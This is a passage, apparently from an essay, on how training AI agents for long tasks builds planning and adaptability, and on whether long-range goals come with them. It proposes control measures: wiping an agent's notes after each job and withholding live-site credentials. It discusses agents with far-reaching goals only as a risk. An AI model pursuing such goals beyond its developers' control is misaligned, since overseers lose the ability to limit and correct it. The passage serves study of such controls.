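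Training probably strengthens the connection. An agent can't finish a sixteen-hour task without planning, keeping track of what it has done and changing course when something fails, so developers who reward success on long tasks reward all three. But such a task doesn't require an agent to care about what happens next year, and Hägele and colleagues found that inconsistency accounted for a larger share of models' errors when the models worked for longer. Planning and flexibility may therefore develop well before coherence or large-scale goals.

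If these features occur together because of developers' choices, developers can also build agents that have some of them without the others. The company with the coding agent could keep the agent's ability to plan but erase its notes after each job and give it no password that works on the live site. It would be harder to control how far into the future the agent's goals extend, because nobody can yet determine that by examining a trained network.
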